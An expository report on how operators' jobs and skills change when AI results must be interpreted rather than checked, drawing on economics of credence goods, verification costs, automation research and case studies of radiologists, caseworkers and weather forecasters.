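# How operators' jobs, skills and responsibilities change when AI results must be interpreted, not checked

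## Checking an AI result and interpreting one

Many jobs now require a person to act on a result from an AI system. A radiologist gets a scan on which the software has outlined one region. A caseworker gets a risk score next to a family's name, an engineer gets a block of code, and a power grid controller gets a forecast of the evening's demand. Psychologists were writing about similar work in the early 1980s, when computers were taking over the routine control of chemical plants and aircraft, and economists and lawyers have since written about it too. This report uses *operator*, a term from those plants, for anyone who has to act on an AI result.

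An operator *checks* an AI result by comparing it against a test, a specification or a known answer, then accepting or rejecting it. This requires a criterion that the operator can apply before acting and that is worth the effort of applying. Without one, the operator has to *interpret* the result, which means deciding what it means in this case, how much weight it deserves and what to do about it.

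Both conditions in that question matter. An answer that arrives a year after the decision is no help in making it. Many other checks are possible but impractical. An engineer who recalculated every figure in an AI's stress analysis by hand might as well have done without the AI. One respondent in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) said that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI." According to MIT Sloan's summary of one line of economic research, AI has made work cheap to produce but not to judge, so the second condition fails more often than it used to.

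### A citation, a program, a risk score, a policy

A lawyer who asks an AI system for precedents may get back a case name with a volume and page number. The lawyer can check whether the case exists by looking it up in Westlaw or Lexis, the two major American legal research databases. Few checks in office work are as clear-cut, but people still skip this one. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such incidents, lists ten fabricated authorities in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous. Vaquill, a legal software vendor, reported that the database's own page listed 2,184 cases worldwide by 10 October 2026.

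Code with tests is similar. A test runs the program on inputs whose correct outputs the engineer already knows, and the program passes or fails. But tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to include. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) gives code that fails only in edge cases as one example of AI quality that users cannot see.

Suppose an AI system estimates from a woman's mammogram that she has a 4% chance of developing breast cancer in the next five years. Her doctor has no correct answer to compare this with, and waiting won't provide one. If she stays healthy, her risk could have been 4% or 1%, and if she develops cancer, 4% may still have been a fair estimate. Or suppose a system advises a town council to close one of its fire stations. The council can check the call volumes and driving times behind the advice, but whether the savings justify slower help for one district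 depends on what the town values. If the station closes, the council also can't observe what would have happened had it stayed open.

*Ground truth* is the correct answer against which one could score a result, if and when it becomes known. For the citation, it is already in a database, but for the mammogram, it becomes known over five years.

The *base rate* is how common a condition is among the cases examined, before considering evidence about any single case. It changes what a result means, sometimes drastically. Suppose a system flags 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy scans (the figures are invented). Among 1,000 women of whom 10 have cancer, it flags 9 women with cancer and about 89 of the 990 without it, so a flag is right about one time in eleven. In a specialist clinic where 200 of 1,000 women have cancer, the same system flags 180 women with cancer and 72 without it,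 so a flag is right about seven times in ten. A doctor who moved between these settings and kept interpreting flags the same way would badly misjudge how likely a flagged patient was to have cancer.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted thing happens. Of all women with a score of 4%, about four in a hundred should develop the disease. A hospital can check the scoring system for this using the records of thousands of past patients, even though nobody can check a single woman's score. Calibration alone is not enough, because a system that gave every woman the base rate would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which women are at higher risk.

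*Contextual information* is what the operator knows about the case and the AI does not, such as an operation that left a scar or a family history missing from the file. It is one of the main reasons to have a person interpret the result. When a person does so, one of the main dangers is *automation bias*, where the operator follows wrong advice from the system or overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it.

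### When the truth appears

Economists sort goods in a very similar way, by when the buyer finds out how good they are. In 1970, Phillip Nelson separated search goods, such as clothes, which a buyer can judge by inspecting them before the purchase, from experience goods, such as wine, which a buyer can judge only by using them (both examples are from Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter's *The Economics of Credence Goods*). In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may not know even afterwards.

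AI results fall on the same spectrum. The citation and the tested code are search goods, which the operator can check. A demand forecast is an experience good. The grid controller has to interpret it tonight but learns the true figure tomorrow, and after several hundred evenings has a fair idea of when the forecast goes wrong. The fire-station advice is a credence good. The single cancer score is close to one, since even the outcome is little evidence of whether the score was right.

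The standard example of a credence good is a car repair. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes a motorist whose car needs only an adjustment and who gets a new engine. The car runs, but it would also have run after the adjustment, so the motorist cannot tell whether the engine was necessary. The motorist would notice only if the mechanic had done too little, because the car would still be broken. Operators get the same incomplete feedback. A doctor who treats a patient on an AI's advice and sees the patient recover cannot tell from the recovery whether the treatment was needed, and a loan officer who follows an AI's advice to refuse an applicant never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

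Dulleck and Kerschbamer also point out that a customer who can make the diagnosis himself may have no credence problem. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person's chance of undergoing one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of a physician or a physician's relative. Doctors and their families may differ from other people in other ways, so the figure is suggestive at best, but the general point holds without it. Whether an operator can check a result depends as much on the operator's skill and tools as on the result. For example, a client has to trust a tax calculation that an accountant can redo in ten minutes.

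The analogy is limited because most of the credence-goods literature is about cheating. In the standard model, which *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) applies to generative AI, a self-interested expert who faces no liability and has no reputation to lose always supplies the cheap treatment and charges the high price. An AI system that outputs a wrong risk score is usually not defrauding anybody. But the person who receives its advice is in the same position as the expert's customer, because neither can tell good advice from bad.

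That position has consequences for which systems get bought. Zhang and colleagues model a choice between a reliable AI product and a faster, less reliable one. Let *v* be the value to a user of the errors avoided, λ the share of users who can recognise that value in advance, and ℓ the loss of speed and convenience, which everybody notices. The reliable product's average perceived advantage is then

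λ*v* − ℓ.

With *v* = 10, ℓ = 3 and one user in five able to judge reliability, this comes to 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1. The better product looks worse, even though it is worth 7 more to each user before any difference in price. This theory has no market data behind it, and the numbers are only an illustration. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that competition alone will supply quality that operators cannot see.

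### Tasks that mix the types, and tasks that move

Few real tasks involve only checking or only interpreting. Even legal citation, a standard example of a checkable result, involves some of both. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Lexis plans to label suspect references by kind: an invented citation, an invented case name attached to a real citation, an invented quotation from a real case, and an invented holding (the legal rule a court laid down) attributed to a real case. A clerk with database access can catch the first three. A false holding is harder to catch because somebody has to read the judgment and decide what it stands for, and competent lawyers regularly disagree about that. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules so that filings must verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A clerk can check whether a case exists,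 but confirming that it is accurately cited may also require interpretation if accuracy includes what the case means. Whether the argument is a good one is a further question that can't be looked up in a database.

Amateur birdwatchers similarly mix checking and interpreting. *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023) is an interview study of people who use an app that identifies birds from photographs or recordings. Some compared their own picture with the app's reference pictures, which is checking, and people who knew birds did this more easily because they knew which features to look at. Users also trusted the app more when it named a species common in the area than when it named a rare one, which is reasoning from a base rate. Some who could not verify an answer set it aside. That is sensible for a hobby, but a doctor with a patient in the room often can't do it.

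Much of what people call checking is looser than comparing a result with a known correct answer. Respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* described searching the web for reputable sites that agree with the AI, or reading the answer through and asking someone if it seemed off. Agreement between sources is often good evidence, but it isn't ground truth, because the websites may have copied one another or the AI may have learned the claim from them. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give the agreement.

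A new tool can also change a task's type. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker, which makes an already easy test easier. Proof checkers go further. These programs accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the steps before it. A mathematician who receives a long AI-written argument in ordinary prose has to work through it and judge it. If the same argument is written in the checker's language, the program determines whether it holds, but the mathematician still has to judge whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem and whether it is interesting.

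Sometimes people can use an AI's advice better if they simply see the correct answer afterwards. In *Advised by an Algorithm*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025) gave online participants 60 seconds to estimate the number of dots in an image, which ranged from 942 to 3,084. Participants then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. The algorithm counted dots in three patches near the edges and scaled up, so its estimate was far too low because the dots clustered in the middle. Over 16 rounds, some participants never learned the true number. For them, the advice was a credence good, meaning they couldn't judge its quality even after using it. Others saw the true number after each round, which made the advice an experience good. They followed the algorithm less and their estimates improved. Explaining how the algorithm worked also made participants follow it less, but their estimates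 didn't improve. Crowd workers estimating dots are very different from radiologists, and Biermann, Horton and Walter warn against reading much into the absolute levels. The comparison between groups is more useful, and it supports arranging for operators to find out how their cases ended.

A criterion also has to be kept accurate. Lawyers use Westlaw and Lexis to check whether a case is real. When the judge in *Mata* attached one of the invented cases to his opinion as a warning, both databases at first included its full text and added links from it to other invented cases, as UNC Law Library recounts. The companies corrected this within days.

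### The pulp mill and the control room

Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) draws on years of fieldwork in mills and offices as they computerised. The pulp-mill workers she studied had judged the process by touch and smell while standing next to it. Afterwards they sat in a control room and watched coloured numbers on screens. Zuboff calls the old know-how action-centred skill. Workers learn it by doing, and it relies on physical cues, such as the feel of the pulp, that need no inference. To interpret a number on a screen, a worker has to reason out how it relates to the other numbers and to what is happening in the plant. Zuboff coined the term *intellective skill* for this combination of abstraction, explicit inference and step-by-step reasoning.

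Workers found the change hard. Burton-Jones's *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?* collects the passages in which they describe losing control and mistrusting the data. "What does that number actually mean?" one of them asked, adding that you had to know this before you could learn to trust the technology. Others trusted the computer too much, a form of automation bias. *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a 1988 review of the book in The Christian Science Monitor, mentions pulp mill operators who came to rely on the computer so completely that they could not recognise a problem on the floor unless it showed on the screen.

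Zuboff's account is rich, but it is based on fieldwork and nobody has tested it much. Burton-Jones reviewed 186 articles that cite the book in leading information-systems journals up to 2011, and found that 153 cite it only in passing and that no quantitative study had tested its theory directly. The mill also differs importantly from present-day AI because its numbers were measurements of pulp in the next room, and a worker who doubted them could, with some trouble, go and look. When an AI estimates a patient's five-year cancer risk, there is nothing comparable to look at.

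According to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), designers see human operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can. Operators are left with an arbitrary set of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, and they must also monitor the machine and step in when it fails.

Bainbridge's argument about monitoring is the earliest clear statement of the move from checking to interpreting. If designers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person, weighing more factors by more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge at some higher level whether its decisions look "acceptable". But if the plant installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for these decisions, the operator has no sound basis for accepting or refusing them. Bainbridge calls this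 an impossible task. She suggests making the computer decide by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even where that is technically second best. In this report's terms, the plant gives up some performance to keep a criterion the operator can apply.

Stepping in is no easier, because manual skill deteriorates without use, and operators learn how a process behaves only by applying what they know and seeing what happens. Before automation, operators would come in a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring lacks that feel in an emergency, when the task is likely to be harder than usual. Bainbridge suspected that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which revisits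 her paper four decades later, repeats her point that the people who supervise automation cannot really be unskilled. Bainbridge concludes, in what she calls perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge draws on other people's studies of plants and cockpits and reports no experiment of her own, so her paper is better evidence for how the problem arises than for how large it is. Her operators also had an advantage that people interpreting AI results lack, because a plant in trouble eventually drives some temperature or pressure past its limit and sets off an alarm. Still, she warns that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too late to recover, and she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". A cancer score of 4% that should have been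 12% sets off no alarm and looks exactly like a correct score.

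## What checking costs and where human judgement gains value

An operator who could check a result still has to decide whether the check is worth making. It is if

cost of the check < (chance of an error) × (loss from the error) × (chance that the check finds it).

Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to draft claim settlements. An error in a draft costs $5,000, 2% of drafts contain one, and a reviewer who reads the file catches 90% of these errors. Each review costs $60 and saves an average of 0.02 × $5,000 × 0.9 = $90, so the insurer should pay for it. If a better version cuts the error rate to 0.5%, a review saves only $22.50 on average, and the insurer should drop it.

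Dropping the review lets more errors through, even though the system has improved. In 10,000 drafts, the old system made 200 errors, and reviewers caught all but 20. The new system makes 50, and without a review all of them get through. The insurer's combined bill for reviews and errors falls from $700,000 to $250,000, so dropping the review is the right choice for the insurer. But if its customers bear the cost of the errors, they are worse off than before.

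The formula leaves out false alarms. If the reviewer also rejects 5% of sound drafts, and each rejection wastes $500 in rework, false alarms reduce the value of each review by about $25. Reviewing a draft from the old system is then worth about $65, barely more than the review's price. Reviewing a draft from the new system has negative value, so the insurer should decline it even if it were free.

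The distribution of errors also matters. An average error rate of 0.5% could come from a tenth of the drafts having a 4% rate and the rest about 0.1%. Reviewing one of the risky drafts is worth $180. An operator who can use contextual information to recognise unusual claims can therefore make checking worth its cost, even where a policy of checking every draft would not be.

The insurer knows the error rate only because somebody has been checking. At $60 a review, the break-even error rate is about 1.3%, and if reviews stop altogether, nobody will notice when errors climb back above it. So a small random sample is worth reviewing, even if no single review pays for itself.

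Comparisons between AI and human work often leave out the cost of checking. GDPval is OpenAI's test of AI systems on professional tasks from 44 occupations. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out that the popular claim that models do such tasks about a hundred times faster and more cheaply counts only the cost of running the model. If a model does a $400 job for $4 and checking it costs $60, the total is $64, which makes the job about six times cheaper.

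All of this assumes that a check exists. The town council has no way to check the advice to close its fire station, so under the formula it has nothing to pay for, but that doesn't justify accepting the advice unread. The insurer would start reviewing again if reviews became cheaper or errors more expensive, but the council would need a new way to measure what it cares about, and for some of its questions there may never be one.

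### Two cost curves

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply a similar comparison to the whole economy. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can.) They line up all tasks from the easiest to automate to the hardest and give each a position *i* between 0 and 1. Each task then has two costs:

cost to automate = *i* / *K*

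cost to verify = *w* × *t* / *S*

Here *K* is computing power combined with the knowledge an AI system can draw on, *w* is the wage of the person verifying, *t* is the time until the ground truth appears, and *S* is that person's stock of experience. Experience lowers the cost of verifying because an expert can often anticipate how something will turn out. "Verify" is therefore broader than "check" and includes some of what an operator does when interpreting.

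A firm automates a task if doing so costs less than the human wage. It can afford to verify the output if verification costs less than *B*, the most it is willing to pay for it. The right-hand side of the insurer's formula is one way to set *B*. These two conditions divide work into four regimes, which the table illustrates with an invented economy of 100 tasks.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
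|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: 30 tasks | Runaway risk zone: 30 tasks |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone: 20 tasks | Pure tacit zone: 20 tasks |

Code that compiles or fails within milliseconds belongs at the top left. Corporate strategy, which takes years to prove right or wrong, moves to the top right once AI can produce it cheaply. A plumber's repair might be an artisan task, since it is easy to see whether the leak has stopped. Mediating a family dispute might be a tacit task.

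Catalini and colleagues call the difference between what AI can affordably do and what people can affordably verify the *measurability gap*. In the table, it is 60 − 50 = 10 tasks. That number is easy to misread because 30 tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and the subtraction offsets 20 of them against the 20 artisan tasks. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the unverified tasks drive the risk, so the gap is only a rough indicator.

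The paper's main prediction is that the gap will widen. More computing power makes every task cheaper to automate, but it doesn't make a five-year outcome arrive sooner or give an expert more experience. It also predicts that experience will shrink, partly because AI takes over the routine work that juniors learn from. Experts who correct AI output produce the data that trains the next system to replace them, which the paper calls the *codifier's curse*.

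Pay should change too. In the model, wages for measurable work fall towards the cost of computing, even if the work used to be prestigious. People gain if they can verify output, accept liability for it or do things nobody has learned to measure. Firms hire expert verifiers where failure is expensive for the firm itself, as in healthcare, finance and defence. Elsewhere, firms deploy AI without them. If the insurer bore only a fifth of the $5,000 loss, a review worth $90 would be worth only $18 to it, and it would stop reviewing long before its customers wanted it to.

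Very little of this has been tested. Catalini and colleagues derive their results mathematically and cite other people's data, but they estimate nothing themselves. They take the wage, the verification budget and the growth of computing power as given, and assume that people get less practice as AI does more. If one cost falls with computing power and the other doesn't, the gap between them widens almost automatically.

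The first AI products to spread widely were chat, images and short pieces of code, which users can judge in seconds. Early systems also happened to be good at these things, so the pattern is only weak evidence that products spread faster when their output is easy to check.

I would expect the argument to be most vulnerable on the cost of verifying.

Proof checkers already verify long mathematical arguments with hardly any expert time, and the model by Catalini and colleagues allows for better tools that shorten the time it takes to learn the truth. But they warn that using AI systems to verify other AI systems creates false confidence, because the two systems may share blind spots. They model this as a penalty for correlated errors, which they assume is large but do not measure. If the two systems' errors overlapped only a little, AI verification could close much of the gap.

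In the model, whether more experienced experts make verification cheaper also depends on their pay, which the model takes as an input. With wages fixed, more experience makes verification cheaper. In an extension where wages rise faster than experience, it makes verification more expensive. For example, if pay rises with experience to the power 1.5, doubling an expert's experience raises the cost of each verification by about 41%.

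Finally, the cost to verify grows with the delay before the outcome is known, even if the expert's review takes only an hour, because the expert remains liable throughout. This is closer to selling insurance than to checking. A doctor who signs off on a five-year cancer risk estimate, for example, accepts responsibility for it without finding out whether it is right.

### Prediction and judgement

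The insurer knew that an error would cost $5,000, but often somebody has to work out what a mistake would cost. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) call this *judgement*, which they define as determining the payoff of each possible action in each possible state of the world. They distinguish it from *prediction*, which uses available information to generate missing information, such as the probability that a card payment is fraudulent. Standard decision theory takes the payoffs as known, whereas Agrawal and colleagues assume that a person has to spend time and effort discovering them.

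Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. The payoffs below are invented. The bank is unsure how much it loses when it refuses an honest customer, who might accept the refusal (a $10 loss) or take their business elsewhere (a $50 loss).

| Action | Payment is legitimate | Payment is fraudulent | Average payoff at a 10% chance of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | +$5 | −$200 | −$15.50 |
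| Refuse, if customers shrug | −$10 | $0 | −$9.00 |
| Refuse, if customers leave | −$50 | $0 | −$45.00 |

If a payment has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, the bank should refuse it if customers would tolerate a mistaken refusal, and approve it if they would leave the bank over one. The fraud prediction is the same in both cases, so the decision depends on what the bank knows about its customers.

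The same table shows why better prediction can make judgement either more or less valuable. A bank with no fraud system, which knows only that 1% of all payments are fraudulent, should approve everything whether customers shrug or leave, so finding out which they do would not change its decision. If a system then picks out payments with a 10% chance of fraud, judgement becomes valuable, because a bank that wrongly believes customers shrug will refuse these payments and lose $29.50 more on each than if it had approved them. But if the system improves until it identifies every fraud with certainty, the bank never refuses an honest customer, so the cost of doing so no longer matters.

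Agrawal and colleagues prove the first half of this more generally. Prediction and judgement make each other more valuable as long as judgement isn't too difficult. When there are many possible states, the effect depends on whether better prediction allows the whole decision to be automated. A bank that can write down its payoffs once can apply them to millions of payments. Influence over those payments then passes from the clerk who used to weigh each one to whoever chose the $50.

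Payoffs are harder to write down in medicine. The paper quotes an imagined AI report that gives a mass in a patient's liver a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Somebody still has to decide what a biopsy is worth in each case, and the answer may differ between a healthy patient and a frail one with the same scan. That judgement should become more valuable as prediction improves, until most of the doubt about the mass is gone.

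This covers only part of what an operator does when interpreting. Margondai and colleagues point out that people use "judgement" to mean both deciding what one wants and skill at evaluating output. Agrawal and colleagues use it in the first sense. A clerk who suspects that the 10% should be 30% is evaluating output, and the payoff table doesn't help with that.

Their model also assumes that only people can do judgement, on the grounds that in 2019 no AI system could work out human payoffs outside simple experiments in closed settings. Catalini and colleagues dispute this for newer systems that plan and act on their own. They have a point, since a bank could have an AI system estimate from its records how many customers leave after a refusal, which would turn that part of the judgement into prediction. But the records would not show how much the bank should care about an honest customer who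 is humiliated at a till and never complains.

### Whether the computer takes the expert tasks

Work can become more important without becoming better paid. Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2025) offers a theory of when automation raises pay, based on two occupations. Accounting clerks used to record transactions and reconcile bank statements, while inventory clerks checked stock against specifications, compiled inventories and computed prices. Computers took over much of the routine work in both occupations, with very different effects.

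| US occupation | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks' pay rose by 39% and their employment fell by about a third, while inventory clerks' pay fell by 13% and their employment nearly tripled.

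Autor and Thompson explain this by the tasks that remained. They assume that an occupation bundles expert and inexpert tasks, and that each worker must be able to do every task the computer doesn't. Accounting clerks lost mostly basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, so fewer people were qualified and those who were could command higher pay. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks and kept counting, stocking and weighing, so more people could do the job and pay fell (Autor and Thompson, 2026, *Beyond Job Displacement*).

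Checking is expert work in some jobs and inexpert work in others. Comparing stock with a specification was one of an inventory clerk's more demanding tasks, so losing it made the job less expert. By contrast, proofreaders, whose 1977 job description included placing the proof and the original copy side by side on a reading board, lost mostly inexpert tasks, so the average expertise of their work rose.

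Autor and Thompson tested the theory across 303 occupations, measuring expertise by the vocabulary of official job descriptions rather than by pay. They counted a word as expert if it is rare in ordinary writing and appears mainly in one field. "Elasticity" qualifies because it is almost always used in economics, but "pernicious" does not because it appears in many fields, though it is also rare. They then compared the tasks listed for each occupation in 1977 and 2018 to find which had disappeared and which were new.

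The results match the theory's unusual prediction that pay and employment move in opposite directions. When the expertise of an occupation's tasks rose by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade, its pay rose by about 1.8% and its employment fell by about 5%, relative to other occupations. By contrast, occupations that gained tasks gained both pay and jobs.

These effects are modest, and the change in expertise alone accounts for less than 4% of the variation in wage growth between occupations. The vocabulary measure also works poorly for managers, whose job descriptions contain vague phrases such as "improve efficiency". The theory assumes that some work always remains for people to do, so it fails for occupations where very little remained, such as telephone operators and several kinds of machine operator. These occupations lost so many jobs that excluding them makes the estimates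 slightly more precise.

Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employment of accounting clerks may have fallen because each clerk became so productive that firms needed fewer of them, rather than because fewer people were qualified. Their model rules out this explanation by assuming that demand grows strongly as the work gets cheaper.

The theory implies that operators who interpret AI results will be paid well if interpreting requires more expertise than the work the AI took over. Claims handlers who used to process simple forms and now deal only with cases that are difficult for the system should become scarcer and better paid. If the system does the difficult assessment and leaves handlers to confirm names and dates, they should become more plentiful and worse paid, even if both jobs have the same title, such as "AI reviewer".

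### Signs of the change at work

In Autor and Thompson's data, routine tasks fell from 50% of the tasks in American job descriptions in 1977 to 32% in 2018, while abstract tasks such as analysis and planning rose from 33% to 54%. When occupations are weighted by size, abstract tasks rose less, from 37% to 49%. An AI model classified the tasks, and the researchers agreed with it on 89 of the 100 they reviewed by hand. Some of the change may be due to differences in the job descriptions, which come from a different catalogue for each year. The figures also predate generative AI, and they can't show a shift from producing analyses to evaluating other people's, because the abstract category includes both.

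Use of AI at work has grown since then. Margondai and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 21% of US workers said in late 2025 that AI did at least some of their work, up from 16% a year earlier. They conclude that the shift towards specifying and verifying work appears in experiments but is barely visible in labour-market data. The best evidence they cite against a large effect so far is a 2025 study in which Humlum and Vestergaard linked chatbot use to payroll records for 25,000 workers in 7,000 Danish workplaces. Two years after adoption began, they found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of eleven occupations exposed to AI.

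That is fairly strong evidence against a rapid change in pay. It is weaker evidence about the content of the work, because a person can work the same hours for the same salary but read drafts instead of writing them. The evidence also covers early chatbots, and systems that carry out long tasks on their own could have a larger effect.

Lee and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI. According to Margondai and colleagues, workers who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. The insurer's formula would predict this, since someone who believes errors are rare has less reason to look for them. Whether this is a problem depends on whether the confidence was justified, which a correlation between confidence and effort can't show. The same trust may be a sensible way to save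 effort with a system that is right 99.5% of the time, but with one that is right 90% of the time it lets through errors that would have been worth finding.

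## What the operator does to interpret a result

Suppose a caseworker on a child-protection hotline has to decide whether someone should visit a family. An AI system has scored the call 17 out of 20, and she has nothing to compare the score with. She can still do several things to interpret it.

Before opening the score, the operator should read the notes of the call and write down what she would do. If she sees the score first and agrees with it, she can't tell whether she would have reached the same judgement on her own or the score influenced her. Forming this first view takes *unaided skill*, which is how well a person does the task without the AI.

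Then she needs to know what the score measures, and for which families. Suppose the developers used one county's records to train the system to predict whether a court would remove a child from home within two years. The score then doesn't measure whether the child is in danger tonight. And if courts in that county removed a child from 30% of the families who scored 17, that figure is probably too high for a county whose courts remove children half as often. She needs enough statistical skill to work out which outcome the score predicts and how common that outcome is among families like this one.

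Next she looks for the evidence the score may rest on. The file lists four earlier calls about the family, and she recognises the caller each time as a relative who is fighting the mother for custody. She can't be sure these calls raised the score, because the system gives no reasons. But a system trained on case records would probably give a family a higher score after four calls, and the records don't mention the dispute. She can notice this only if she knows the field and how its records get written. She also has to reason from a number back to events, which Zuboff's pulp-mill workers found hard to learn.

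Her first view was that the family didn't need a visit, so she has a disagreement to reconcile. She can keep her view, adopt the system's or arrive at a new one. Rereading the file because of the 17, she might notice two missed hospital appointments that worry her more than the calls do. She needs to be able to change her mind for a reason, without digging in or giving way to a number. (A formula for combining two opinions can tell her how far to move, if she knows how reliable each one is and how much evidence they share.)

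To decide whether a family should be visited, the operator has to weigh a needless visit, which would frighten the family, against leaving a child in danger. Agrawal and colleagues call this judgement, and it could justify a visit even if she thinks danger is unlikely.

Last, she records her first view, the score, what she found and why she made her decision. A supervisor can then review her reasoning without waiting two years for the outcome, and the office can eventually compare her decisions to overrule the score with what happened to those families. The skill she needs is putting her reasons into words, which experienced people often find difficult because they know more than they can explain.

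In practice, operators rarely do all of this. Which parts they do depends on how much time they have, what other information they have, and when they find out whether the result was right, if they ever do.

### Three departments in one hospital

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital they call Urbanside. Starting in January 2019, they watched the radiologists work for more than 500 hours over ten months, took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews. One department looked for lung cancer on CT scans, another for breast cancer on mammograms, and a third estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays.

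Each department had its own AI tool. All three tools used neural networks and had done well in published tests, but none gave reasons for its results. In every department, the radiologists formed a view before they looked at the AI's result. The result usually differed from their view, which left them less certain. Nobody could tell at the time which was right, because it may take months or years to learn whether a spot on a scan is cancer.

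Only the lung radiologists regularly used the AI's results. They were looking for nodules, small round spots that can be cancerous, among hundreds of similar spots that are vessels or bone. When the tool circled a spot they had passed over, they scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the scan, since a blood vessel continues from slice to slice and a nodule stops abruptly. They also changed the contrast to judge the spot's density and pulled up older scans to see whether it had grown. In one case, the tool marked three spots that a radiologist, Dr T, had not. He examined each one, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis.

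Lebovitz and colleagues call these *AI interrogation practices*, meaning the things experts do to relate an AI's claims to their own knowledge. The name is slightly misleading, because the radiologists never got an explanation from the tool. Dr T didn't learn why it had circled those spots. He examined the scan himself, using the circles to decide where to look. This worked because a CT scan contains far more information than anyone takes in on a first pass.

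The breast radiologists had much less time for it. Each typically assessed over 100 patients a day, spending less than three minutes on each. They also had little to gain. The tool often marked scars, or calcium deposits that had not changed for years, and the radiologists had already dismissed these using earlier images. Nor did they feel able to cancel a biopsy because the tool had marked nothing at a place that worried them, as one radiologist explained. So the tool could add to their work but could hardly ever reduce it. After years of this, they gave its marks a quick look and, in the words of one radiologist, would "blow so many things off".

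In the bone-age department, the obstacle was a shortage of evidence. A radiologist there compares a single X-ray with a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age. The tool gave ages such as 11 years 8 months, which is finer than the textbook allows. One radiologist, Dr D, put a child between 8 and 9 and saw that the tool's answer was close to 10. She wanted to find out why, but all she could do was look at the same X-ray and the same textbook again, and she kept her original answer. Software that highlights which parts of an X-ray influenced the result existed for this algorithm, but Urbanside had not installed it. (Whether such explanations help people is a separate matter.)

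Some of the bone-age disagreements may not have mattered. Published studies had found that the tool agreed with radiologists on whether a child's bone age was normal or abnormal in over 95% of cases, yet at Urbanside the tool and the radiologists gave different ages in most cases. These findings are compatible because two different estimates, such as 8½ and 9¾, may both fall within the normal range for the same child. If the treating doctor only needs to know whether the bone age is normal, a radiologist who asks what the result is for can disregard many of these differences.

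Interrogation takes time. Lebovitz and colleagues report that all three departments spent extra time even on simple cases, but they give no figure in minutes. A radiologist asks a colleague for a second opinion only when in doubt, but the AI supplies one for every patient. One extra minute for each of 100 mammograms would add an hour and forty minutes to a day that already includes up to five hours of reading them. If a hospital buys such a tool to save time and sets its schedules accordingly, its radiologists are therefore likely to open the AI's result and ignore it.

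The study is good evidence of how people interpret AI results and what gets in their way. It can't show that interrogation improved anyone's diagnosis, because Lebovitz and colleagues had no long-term patient outcomes. The lung radiologists ended up more confident, but they might have been wrong. The breast radiologists may have been right to ignore a tool that raised so many false alarms. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back about a spot the tool had not marked, and a colleague judged it benign after seeing new images, so the tool may have been right, though nobody could be sure.

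Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that interrogation depends on whether the AI reduces the expert's doubts, how much time the expert has and how rich the other evidence is. The lung department differed from the others on more than one of these, so a comparison of three departments also can't separate the possible causes. Urbanside was a well-resourced hospital with leading specialists, and Lebovitz and colleagues expect less engagement in places with fewer resources.

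According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol want a clear separation between the work of AI systems and that of radiologists, because sharing cases like this leaves doctors "stuck between distrust and dependence".

### Weather forecasts, which come true or don't

Weather forecasters also have to act before they know what the weather will be, but they find out within hours or days. They have worked with computer forecasts since the late 1950s, so they have had decades to learn how these forecasts change the job.

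Leonard Snellman, who ran scientific services for the western region of the US National Weather Service, warned of "meteorological cancer" in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (Snellman, 1977). By then the service's computers were producing local forecasts, such as the chance of rain in a given city, as well as weather maps. A forecaster could accept this guidance, put it into words and go home without using any knowledge of meteorology. Snellman complained that forecasters were becoming communicators. He blamed the incentives as well as the machines, because managers usually criticised forecasters who departed from the guidance when they turned out to be wrong, but seldom praised them when they were right.

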